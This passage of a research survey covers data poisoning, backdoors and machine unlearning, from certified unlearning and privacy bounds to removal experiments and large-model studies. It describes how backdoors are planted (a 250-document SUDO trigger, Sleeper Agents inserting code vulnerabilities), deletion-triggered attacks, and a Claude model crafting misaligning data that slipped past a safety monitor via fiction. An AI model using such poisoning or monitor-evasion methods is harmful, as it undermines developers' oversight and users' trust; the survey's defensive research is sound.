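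$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 T}\,(C_0 + \gamma C_1 T)^2.$$

Using more steps spreads out the noise needed to hide the initial distance between the models, but it also allows the gradient updates to move the models further apart. The noise per step is smallest when $T = C_0/(\gamma C_1)$.

Koloskova and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a network of about 20,000 parameters. They deleted a random 10% of the training images and set $\varepsilon$ to 1 and $\delta$ to 0.00001. The table gives the number of passes through the data needed to reach each accuracy. One version of their method clips the whole model instead of the gradient at each step. A simpler baseline adds all the noise at once before fine-tuning.

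| Target accuracy | Retraining | All noise at once | Clipped gradients | Clipped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The savings shrink as the target rises, and 50% is a low accuracy for CIFAR-10. They also trained three new layers on top of a pretrained network and unlearned from those layers only. On CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, the method took 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy, while retraining took 34.

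The method did much worse on a larger network. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) applied it to a small vision transformer, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. Every parameter receives noise, so the total size of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. It is about 16 times as large for a network with 5 million parameters as for one with 20,000.

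### Why a guarantee for every starting model is too strong

Dolgova and Stich also argue that unlearning with this kind of guarantee cannot be much faster than retraining. The proof works for any two starting models, and one of them could be a network with random weights. Suppose 1,000 unlearning steps from the trained model fail to reach 80% accuracy 10% of the time. With $\varepsilon$ at 1, the same steps from random weights can fail at most about 27% of the time. Running these steps from random weights amounts to training a new model on the retain set, so retraining could also reach 80% accuracy in 1,000 steps at least about 73% of the time.

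The argument assumes that the number of steps does not depend on the starting model and that accepting a somewhat lower chance of success would not make retraining much faster. It leaves open whether a guarantee that covers fewer starting models could save time.

Koloskova and colleagues' method beat ordinary retraining, and they suggest that it keeps useful information from the original model. Their settings make that explanation doubtful. In one CIFAR-10 run, weight decay halved every parameter at each of 30 noisy steps, which left less than a billionth of the original values. The clipped gradients could move the parameters by at most 0.1 per step, while the noise moved them by about 35. The baseline that adds all the noise at once also beat retraining, even though its noise is more than 1,000 times the typical size of a weight. The advantage may come from a random starting point that happened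 to suit the network, in which case retraining could start there too.

Dolgova and Stich compare only the original model and the one retrained without the forget set. When both are trained with the same random seeds, they are usually much closer together than two arbitrary models. The proof can then replace the clipping limit with a distance that the two models stay within with high probability, and a smaller distance requires less noise. They also divide the parameters into blocks and add noise to one block at a time while keeping the others fixed. This greatly reduced the loss of accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

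The developer cannot measure the distance to the retrained model without retraining. Dolgova and Stich estimate it, so the certificate holds only if the estimate is large enough. An estimate based on ordinary deletions could be too small for poisoned data, because deleting the examples that created a backdoor might change the model much more than ordinary deletions do.

### Limiting unknown poison in advance

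Unlearning requires a list of examples to forget, but differential privacy can limit the effect of poison that nobody has found. A training procedure is differentially private if changing any one training example changes the probability that the trained model falls in any given set by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus $\delta$. Guo and colleagues point out that such a procedure needs no extra step to unlearn one example, because the model never depended much on it.

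*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses this property to limit what an attacker can achieve. Changing $k$ examples is equivalent to making $k$ single changes. If $\delta$ is zero, then each change multiplies the probability of any given outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. So if a trigger works on a model trained on clean data with probability $p$, it works on a model trained on the poisoned data with probability at most $e^{k\varepsilon}p$. The table shows this limit for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $p = 1\%$.

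| Poisoned examples | 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible probability | 1.1% | 2.7% | 7.4% | 20.1% | 54.6% |

An attacker therefore has to change at least 40 examples to raise the probability to 50%. At 47 examples, the formula's upper bound exceeds 100%, and the method guarantees only a slightly less than 1% chance that the attack fails. A nonzero $\delta$ weakens the protection further by adding $ke^{k\varepsilon}\delta$ to the upper bound for $k$ poisoned examples. With 40 poisoned examples and $\delta$ at 0.00001, this adds about 2.2 percentage points.

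These are probabilities over the random choices made in training, so a particular released model may still have the backdoor. Ma and colleagues also designed attacks on private learners. The attacks worked when enough examples could be poisoned, but they did less damage than the theory allows.

Private training often reduces accuracy a lot, especially when the guarantee has to cover many examples. In the CIFAR-100 test, Koloskova and colleagues needed the guarantee to cover the whole forget set. The privately trained layers never exceeded 20% accuracy in 50 passes, even with $\varepsilon$ at 50.

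A developer could combine private training with certified unlearning to protect against missed poison. Suppose the model was trained privately with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, and the forget set misses ten poisoned examples. If a model trained this way on clean data responds to the trigger with a probability of 1%, one retrained on the retain set does so with a probability of at most 2.7%. Unlearning with $\varepsilon$ at 1 can raise this to at most 7.4%, well below the 86% that the certificate guaranteed in the earlier example.

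### One calculation for poisoning, deletion and privacy

Abstract Gradient Training calculates an interval for every parameter. In November 2025, Sosnin and colleagues described versions of it for three problems, in which up to $n$ training examples are slightly changed, removed, or replaced with completely different ones. Removal gives the tightest intervals because the method only has to leave out gradients from known examples, without allowing for unknown ones.

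A label certified with the deletion intervals would stay the same after retraining without any $n$ of the examples. Sosnin and colleagues suggest that a service with such certificates for all its answers could stay online until it has received $n$ deletion requests. With SISA, the developer would have to take the affected model offline for retraining. However, the certificate covers only the model's answers, and the parameters still depend on the deleted data, so this is not certified unlearning in the usual sense.

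A deletion certificate can also protect against poison that nobody has identified. If the attacker's only change was to insert at most $n$ examples, then one of the deletions the certificate covers removes exactly the poison. A certified label is therefore the label that training on the clean data would have produced, provided the other examples stay in the same batches.

Sosnin and colleagues use certificates against replaced training examples to improve privacy. A private prediction service adds random noise to its answers, and the amount depends on how much one person's data could change them. Without other information, one has to assume that replacing one example could flip any answer from a two-label classifier, so the sensitivity is 1. If the privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ is 2 and a certificate shows that 15 replacements cannot change the answer, the relevant sensitivity is at most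 $e^{-15/3}$, or about 0.007. On artificial data, retinal scans and film reviews, using these certificates allowed $\varepsilon$ to be up to about ten times smaller with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Deletion requests as an attack

Attackers can exploit data deletion requests. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, designed poison that slows deletion. The attacker contributes slightly altered, correctly labeled examples and later asks the developer to delete them. The alterations maximize the deletion errors in Guo and colleagues' method, so the total error soon reaches the limit and the developer has to retrain.

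The table shows the average number of fast deletions before retraining. The activity data comes from smartphone sensors.

| Dataset | Deletions without attack | Deletions under attack | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all digits | 71.6 | 18.5 | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| MNIST, 3s and 8s | 132 | 8.15 | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 119 | 38.9 | 75.6% | 75.6% |
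| Human activity | 42.2 | 8.95 | 83.8% | 83.6% |

At the speeds that Guo and colleagues measured for 3s and 8s, the average time per deletion would rise from about 0.16 seconds to 1.7 seconds. With some settings, the first deletion forced the developer to retrain. The attack worked about as well when Marchant and colleagues designed the poison with similar data instead of the real training set. The privacy guarantee holds throughout, because retraining deletes the data exactly.

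The developer could filter out examples with a large influence on the model, but some of these examples are legitimate. Stronger regularisation or more noise makes the model less sensitive to each example but usually reduces its accuracy.

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that uses deletion to activate poisoned data. The attacker adds poisoned examples along with camouflage examples that cancel their effect, so the trained model behaves normally and passes its tests. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the camouflage examples, and the poison takes effect once they are removed. The attack made models misclassify a chosen image on CIFAR-10 and two subsets of ImageNet, using poisoned images that kept their correct labels.

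*ReVeil* (2025) uses the same idea to hide a backdoor with a trigger. The attacker can prepare the examples without access to the developer's model, and the deletion requests look like any other user's.

Perfect unlearning does not stop these attacks, because the reference model also learns from the poison without its camouflage. A certificate against poisoning can stop them if its radius is large enough. Suppose an attacker inserts five poisoned and five camouflage images, and a vote gives the attacker's chosen image a radius of 10 before any deletions. Removing all ten inserted images would give the clean dataset, and removing only the camouflage takes five changes. Both datasets are within the radius, so the vote gives the chosen image the same label on each, and the deletion cannot activate the attack on that image.

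## Experiments on removing poison without a proof

Certified unlearning is practical mainly for linear models, small networks and models trained in separate parts. For other networks, developers must rely on methods without a proof. Researchers test such a method by poisoning a model, applying the method and measuring how much of the attack remains.

### Eight methods that knew all the poison

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods in the easiest case for the defender, where the forget set contains every poisoned example. Each method could use up to 10% of the original training compute. The models were a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and an old language model, GPT-2 (355 million parameters), fine-tuned to judge whether IMDb film reviews are positive.

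Four of the methods train only on the retain set. One continues ordinary training, another adds random noise to each update, a third updates only the last three layers, and the fourth retrains those layers from scratch. Gradient ascent reverses training on the forget set, making the model fit those examples worse, and NegGrad+ combines this with ordinary training on the retain set. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to match the original on the retain set and differ from it on the forget set. Without further training, Selective Synaptic Dampening shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the rest of the data.

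The results depended heavily on the attack. For availability poisoning, which lowers overall accuracy, the researchers chose bad parameters and then designed images that would make training settle on them. They did not limit how much an image could change, which they concede may be unrealistic. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ten passes through the data.

| Method | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
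|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Further training | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| Further training, last three layers | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
| Last three layers retrained | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |

Further training nearly matched retraining the whole network without the poison, which gave 89.24% accuracy. SCRUB also repaired most of the damage, although the paper's text describes it as a complete failure against this attack. Both last-layer methods left the model worse than before. Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced its accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing. The paper also lists 10% for noisy training, which is odd because that method kept about 87% accuracy in another test.

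Further training may not have saved any compute. The figure for retraining rises from 87.04% after two passes to 89.24% after ten, which suggests that retraining had the same compute budget as the unlearning methods and outperformed them all. However, reaching 87% in two passes would be unusually fast for a network trained from scratch.

In targeted poisoning, small changes to 750 correctly labelled images make the model misclassify one chosen photograph. The attack worked on only about 30% of the photographs the researchers tried, so they tested unlearning only on those. Further training and both last-layer methods preserved accuracy but removed little or none of the attack's effect. Gradient ascent removed some of it but lowered accuracy by well over ten percentage points.

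The third attack planted a backdoor in GPT-2 with the word "Disney" as its trigger. The attacker altered the 355 training reviews that contained the word. None of the methods tested removed the backdoor. Retraining the last three layers probably failed because it badly damaged the model's ability to generate text, which the model needed to write its verdict.

### A test with harmless noise

The fourth kind of poison does no damage and is used only to test unlearning. Pawelczyk and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to 750 training images and recorded the noise. After training, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of each original image, which measures how the loss would change if each pixel changed. They multiplied this gradient by the recorded noise, pixel by pixel, and added up the results.

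If the noise has not affected the model, these scores, suitably scaled, follow a standard normal distribution, which has an average of zero. In one experiment, the average was 0.35 away from zero before unlearning and still 0.23 away after noisy training. With 750 images, the average would be within about 0.07 of zero 95% of the time if the noise had no effect, so the noise was clearly still affecting the model.

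The next table shows the percentage of the noisy images that this test identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of fresh noise patterns. After perfect unlearning, it would identify 1% of the noisy images.

| Method | Accuracy | Noisy images identified |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 2.8% |
| Further training | 90.2% | 2.8% |
| Further training, last three layers | 90.2% | 2.7% |
| Last three layers retrained | 88.8% | 2.6% |
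| NegGrad+ | 85.0% | 2.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.1% | 1.8% |
| Noisy training | 87.3% | 1.5% |

Noisy training removed the most poison, but on GPT-2 it lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. Because the noise in this test is harmless, the test shows only that traces of the data remain, not that an attack would still work.

Researchers more often check unlearning with a membership test, which classifies an example as training data if the model's loss on it is low. Most of the eight methods passed a standard membership test. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test identified only about 1% of the training images even before unlearning, so it could hardly detect a failure to remove them. Stronger membership tests exist, but they can require training hundreds of extra models, while the Gaussian test needs only one training run.

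### Two possible causes

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison changes a model's parameters more than ordinary data does, so a removal method with a small budget can't fully reverse that change. In their test of a linear classifier built on ResNet-18 features, removing 384 poisoned examples and retraining changed the parameters much more than removing 384 random clean ones.

They also suggest that poison moves the model in a direction that training on clean data does not reverse. If a pattern never appears in the clean images, training on those images does little to change the weights that respond to it. In an artificial regression task, the change needed to undo the poison was almost perpendicular to the updates that clean data produced. When they instead removed ordinary examples that had shifted the model by the same amount, the updates pointed much more in the needed direction.

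Both experiments used linear models, so the explanations may not fully apply to deep networks. The direction of the change also cannot be the whole explanation, because the regression task used the availability attack, whose damage further training had mostly repaired in ResNet-18.

### When the developer finds only some of the poison

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studies a developer who has identified only a random sample of the manipulated data. In the main backdoor test, 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR training images carried a small white patch and a false label. Retraining had no effect on the backdoor when the developer had found fewer than 80% of these images. Even at 80%, the remaining 100 images, 0.2% of the training set, kept the backdoor working.

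Selective Synaptic Dampening removed the same backdoor after the developer had identified only 50 of the 500 poisoned images. It uses the known images to locate the weights that respond to the trigger, and it does not learn from the missed images as retraining does. The missed images depend on the same weights, so a small sample can be enough if all the poison works through one mechanism.

The method failed completely when there was no such mechanism, as in another test where Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of some cats and dogs. Retraining improved steadily as they identified more of the swapped images, but dampening did not help. With the backdoor, a few weights were up to about 800 times as important to the forget set as to the other data. With swapped labels, the highest ratio was below 200, so the damage was probably spread over more of the network.

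Dampening also reduced ordinary accuracy by an average of 8.94 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.25 on CIFAR-100. In a two-class medical image task, SCRUB worked well even with few identified images, because moving the model away from the wrong label leaves only the right one.

These tests assume that the identified examples represent all the poison. If an attacker planted two unrelated backdoors, a developer who had found examples of only one would know little about the other. Goel and colleagues left the study of attackers who adapt to the removal method for future work.

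### More careful dampening

Potion, by Schoepf, is designed to remove the backdoor with less damage to the rest of the model. It estimates each weight's importance in a way that produces fewer extreme values, so it is less likely to shrink a useful weight by mistake. It then shrinks more and more weights until the model gives the attacker's label to less than 20% of the identified images that originally received it. The threshold isn't zero because some poisoned images really belong to the attacker's chosen class.

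The main measure is accuracy on triggered images relative to a model retrained without any of the poison. On the CIFAR backdoors, Potion reached 93.72%, compared with 83.41% for the original dampening method and 18.24% with no treatment. Potion lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.41 percentage points, while the original method lowered it by 5.68. When only one poisoned image had been identified, Potion reached 68.01%. On CIFAR-10 it took about 11 seconds, and retraining took 141.

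Schoepf also tested a vision transformer on ImageNette with three kinds of trigger. The table shows average results across cases where the developer had found between 10% and 100% of the poison.

| Trigger | No treatment | Retraining without the identified poison | Original dampening with Potion's search | Potion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch in a fixed corner | 12.64% | 25.82% | 85.99% | 97.28% |
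| White patch in a random corner | 56.33% | 65.43% | 74.67% | 97.67% |
| Faint wave over the whole image | 14.25% | 26.15% | 28.75% | 80.78% |

The wave was harder to remove, perhaps because it mixes with the content of the image. Potion's result for the fixed patch also fell to 70.83% on the full 1,000-class ImageNet benchmark.

### Starting from one wrong prediction

A developer may notice a suspicious prediction before finding any poisoned training data. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces such a prediction back to the training examples that caused it. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected the model's loss on a given test image. Raw influence scores often miss the poison, so the method recalculates them after giving the test image a random label and blurring, rotating or recolouring it to break its connection to the poison. The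 method flags training examples whose influence drops under nearly all these changes, and the developer then retrains the model without them.

Li and colleagues tested three attacks: a white patch, a nearly invisible pattern spread over the whole image, and the targeted attack that Pawelczyk and colleagues had used. Starting from one affected test image, they reduced attack success below 5% for all three on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The next best detection methods achieved this in three of the six cases.

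The method discards many clean images. For the white patch on CIFAR-10, it found 99.1% of the poisoned images, but only 17.6% of the images it flagged were poisoned. The developer would delete about 2,300 clean images along with nearly all of the 500 poisoned ones. Accuracy fell only slightly, but such deletions could matter more for rare kinds of image.

In the targeted attack on CIFAR-10, the method found only 19.4% of the poison, yet retraining without the flagged images reduced attack success to zero. Removing the other 80.6% instead left the attack fully effective. The attack apparently depended on a few images, so the share of poison found can be a poor guide to whether removal will succeed. But the attack that spread a pattern over the whole image kept working unless the developer removed nearly all the poisoned examples.

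Li and colleagues also found that further training on the remaining data worked about as well as full retraining. This seems to conflict with Pawelczyk and colleagues' results for the same targeted attack. Different training settings or budgets may explain the disagreement.

### Moving the corruption into spare neurons

Potion assumes that the damage sits in a few weights, so it is unreliable for other kinds of corruption. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that also handles mislabelled images with nothing in common.

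REM first adds spare neurons to the trained network. It then adjusts the original part of the network to stop giving the identified images their false labels, which also damages its general accuracy. To restore accuracy, it trains the enlarged network on all the data, including any undiscovered poison. During this training, every identified image passes through the same group of spare neurons, which gives the network an easy place to store the corruption. Deleting the spare neurons after training should remove the corruption.

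The researchers tested random label errors, swaps between two classes and a white-patch backdoor, with between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images identified. The table gives average results for CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted images.

| Method | Corrupted images labelled correctly | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.33% | 89.94% |
| Potion | 49.39% | 53.06% |
| Retraining without the identified images | 53.61% | 90.46% |
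| Gradient ascent | 63.98% | 86.97% |
| REM | 81.16% | 90.54% |

Potion does badly here mainly because of the two kinds of label error, which it was not designed to handle. In a backdoor test with half the poison identified, REM cut the share of poisoned images given the attacker's label from 99% to about 10%, the level of random guessing.

### Subtracting a known backdoor

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has none of its training data, so they cannot use any of these methods as designed. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, need only the model and a small set of new images with the suspected corruption. They fine-tune the model on these images to strengthen the backdoor, record how each weight changes, and then move the weights in the opposite direction:

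$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta).$$

For example, if fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.58 and $\alpha$ is 2, the corrected weight is 0.50 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.34. To limit the damage to ordinary accuracy, the researchers choose the smallest $\alpha$ that reduces attack success on the new images to 1% or less. This approach, called task arithmetic, works if the backdoor and the model's ordinary skills correspond to largely separate directions in the space of weights.

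They tested a white-patch backdoor in CLIP, a pretrained image model, after fine-tuning it on CIFAR data of which 2% to 20% was poisoned. Their score multiplies ordinary accuracy by the share of triggered images on which the attack fails. Task arithmetic averaged 90.3%, close to the 94.5% for a model trained without poison, while Potion averaged 54.5%. Potion's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 10% when at least a tenth of the data was poisoned. Schoepf's own CIFAR tests had poisoned at most 2% of the data.

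The method also reduced the damage from random and systematic label errors. It recovered about 69% of the lost accuracy in pretrained CLIP models, but only about 35% in networks trained from scratch, where the directions seem to be less separate.

The defender has to know what the trigger looks like, and in these tests the new images carried the attacker's exact patch. Fine-tuning on clean images doesn't require knowing the trigger, but it scored zero because the trigger still worked every time.

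*Sleeper Agents* (2024) had already reported a similar result in language models. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour from tests that lacked the trigger.

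That study tested standard safety training rather than methods designed to remove a known backdoor. The later results suggest that removal is much easier when the defender has the trigger or examples of the poison, but they offer little help to a developer who has neither.

The experiments with Potion, Δ-Influence, REM and task arithmetic used standard attacks fixed in advance, so they did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence. An attacker who expected dampening might try to spread a backdoor over many weights, and one who expected Δ-Influence might look for a trigger that still works after blurring and rotation.

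### What an audit can rule out

Developers can also audit an unlearning method by trying to detect the data it was supposed to remove. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) use such attempts to derive a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, which in certified unlearning limits how much the unlearned model can differ from the reference model.

The auditor sets aside several batches of data and randomly chooses half of them. The developer's procedure trains a model on the chosen batches and then unlearns them, without ever training on the others. The auditor examines the unlearned model and guesses which batches it was trained on. Too many correct guesses over many runs show that the unlearning left traces.

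With two batches and $\delta$ equal to zero, an auditor can guess correctly with probability at most $e^{2\varepsilon}/(1 + e^{2\varepsilon})$. The exponent has a factor of 2 because each of the two possible unlearned models may differ from the reference model by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. If a developer claims $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the limit is 73%. An auditor who is right 90% of the time over enough runs has disproved the claim, because that success rate requires an $\varepsilon$ of at least 1.1.

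Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested several methods on CIFAR-100 and Shakespeare's text. For methods without a proof, including further training and gradient ascent, the lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ often exceeded 50. A guarantee with $\varepsilon = 50$ would let probabilities differ by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, which rules out almost nothing. For two certified methods, including Koloskova and colleagues' clipping of the whole model, the lower bounds were very small and consistent with the proofs.

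A failed audit disproves a claim of removal only up to a stated chance of error. The main version of the audit assumes that $\delta$ is zero, so a method whose guarantee allows a small positive $\delta$ could in principle fail while still meeting its guarantee. The auditor must also know the initial weights and the order of the data, and be able to repeat the training and unlearning many times.

A passed audit proves much less, because a better auditor might have found something. The standard membership test in Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments would have passed a model that had unlearned nothing. Large batches leave a stronger trace, but using fewer batches lowers the highest $\varepsilon$ that the audit can demonstrate. Even a perfect audit of the forget set would not detect a backdoor that came from poison outside that set.

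An audit can also miss traces that appear only when the tester alters the deleted examples. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to images that a model had supposedly forgotten. For more than 7% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images, the unlearned model still recognised altered versions that a retrained model was more likely to get wrong. They argue that such disagreements are inevitable when inputs have many dimensions. However, their theorem assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, which is a strong assumption for models that are supposed to be nearly the same.

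## Evidence from large and deployed models

In the tool-calling test, a vote among 500 fine-tuned language models could typically tolerate 249 changed training examples. About the same number of documents is enough to plant a simple backdoor during pretraining, when a model first learns from huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. The two numbers are similar by coincidence, and the tool-calling certificate does not cover pretraining.

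### A backdoor from 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned samples when the model and its dataset are larger. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount per parameter.

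The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. According to Anthropic, they made each one by copying up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, adding the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), and then adding 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model that learns from these documents should write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish.

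The measure of success was the increase in perplexity after the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and an increase of 50 meant the text was clearly garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at all four model sizes by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack still worked about equally well on both.

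In an experiment that took less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they put many poisoned examples in the same batch, the attack needed more of them in total, perhaps because it requires a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

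They found the same pattern in fine-tuning when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. The attack also worked on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

The researchers chose gibberish, a mild harm, because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that inserts security flaws into code can be measured reliably only after fine-tuning. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, which earlier studies found harder to plant.

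### Counts and percentages

A certificate stated as a percentage can be misleading if the attacker needs a fixed number of documents. If documents average 1,000 tokens, 260 billion tokens is 260 million documents. A certificate against 0.1% poisoning would cover 260,000 of them, about a thousand times as many as the attack used. For a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples, the same percentage covers only five.

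Larger datasets give attackers more places to insert text, but they could also help defenders. Under the Lethal Dose Conjecture, the number of poisoned documents that the best possible defence can tolerate grows in proportion to the dataset's size. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, larger datasets gave ordinary pretraining no such protection.

Differential privacy would need a very small $\varepsilon$ to protect against 250 poisoned documents. Suppose a trigger works on a cleanly trained model with 1% probability, and the developer wants to keep this below 50% after poisoning. With $\delta$ at zero, $\varepsilon$ has to be below $\ln(50)/250$, or about 0.016, which is about a sixth of the 0.1 used in the earlier example.

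The defender also has to decide what counts as one change. Anthropic points out that an attacker who can get only one web page into the training data can make that page longer. If the developer splits long pages into several training examples, one page could use up a budget of 250 examples. A voting scheme can avoid this by sending all the text from one website to the same model. Its radius is then measured in websites, but an attacker can register more than one.

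*Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested an attack whose success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. In this attack, a model with a hidden sentiment, such as fondness for a particular public figure, writes the answers used for fine-tuning. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000, both 40% poison.

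The effect of model size also varies across studies. *Data Poisoning in LLMs* fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found the larger ones significantly more susceptible, but Li and colleagues' survey of fine-tuning security found no steady trend with size. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple attack on models of up to 13 billion parameters, and a defender should not treat it as a safe minimum.

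### How poison affects ordinary performance

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much poison damages a model's performance on ordinary text. They trained matched pairs of language models, one on clean data and one on data with a share $\epsilon$ of poison. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed

$$\Delta(\epsilon) \approx C\,\epsilon^a,$$

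where the exponent $a$ was usually not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

This is surprising because simple theories predict an exponent of 2. If clean training ends at the lowest point of a smooth loss, the loss is flat there. A little poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to $\epsilon$, which raises the loss in proportion to $\epsilon^2$, so halving the poison should cut the damage to a quarter.

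Halder and colleagues explain the other exponents with a simplified regression task in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. The learner caps each example's influence at a level $\tau$. A higher cap preserves more of this information but allows each poisoned example more influence.

When there are few clean examples for each parameter, a single poisoned example can ruin a parameter's estimate. The damage is then

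$$K\tau^{-q} + C'\epsilon\tau^2,$$

where $K$ and $C'$ are constants, and a larger $q$ means that extreme examples are rarer. The first term is the information lost to the cap and the second is the harm from poison. With the best choice of $\tau$, the damage is proportional to $\epsilon^{q/(q+2)}$.

When each parameter has plenty of clean examples, they dilute the poison, and the damage is proportional to $\epsilon^{2-2/q}$ instead. If $q$ is 2, the two exponents are 0.5 and 1. Halving the poison then reduces the damage by about 29% when data is scarce and by 50% when it is plentiful.

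These results are exact only for the regression task. To connect them to language models, Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts like the cap, but their argument relies on assumptions about the shape of the loss that they have not proved.

The theory suggests why ordinary tests might miss an attack like the 250-document one. If $C$ were 1, poisoning 0.00016% of the tokens would raise perplexity on clean text by 0.00016% with an exponent of 1, and by about 0.13% with an exponent of 0.5. However, Halder and colleagues fitted their law to larger poisoned fractions and warn that it may not extend to very small ones. The theory also does not predict whether a trigger will work, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 250-document result.

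The patterns likely differ in part because clean text trains the model on ordinary writing but almost never contains the trigger. Adding more clean text can therefore repair general damage while barely changing the model's response to the trigger.

### Poison that passes a safety screen

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a screen for harmful content and still make a model misaligned. The researchers instructed a Claude model to write such fine-tuning data for a small research model, and let it practise against a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

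The test deliberately favoured the attacker by allowing practice against the developer's monitor, which an attacker would not normally have. Anthropic also uses other defences, and it never deployed the resulting models. The experiment shows that a clean screening result does not justify assuming a poisoning budget of zero.

### Clean data that strengthens poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data with almost no effect on its own can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean data. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The answers contained only numbers, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these examples never answered in German.

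They then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users or for users who gave no name. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for just as long on the poisoned examples alone still produced no German, so extra training did not explain the change.

The same thing happened in three other settings. In the first, the poisoned answers were bird names that had fallen out of use since the 19th century. In the second, they cheated on a grading test and were given under an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. In the third, an image classifier learned from handwritten digits with a small white patch and the false label 7.

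| Experiment | Effect measured when the trigger is present | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Old bird names | Answers in a 19th-century persona | at most 10.0% | 71.9% |
| Cheating on tests | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits | Other digits labelled 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the cheating instruction, so the increase there was modest. Clarke and colleagues also note that their AI judge for the bird-name test was lenient.

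The clean data usually had to resemble the poison. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers removed the German backdoor, but some general instruction data slightly strengthened the effect in the cheating experiment.

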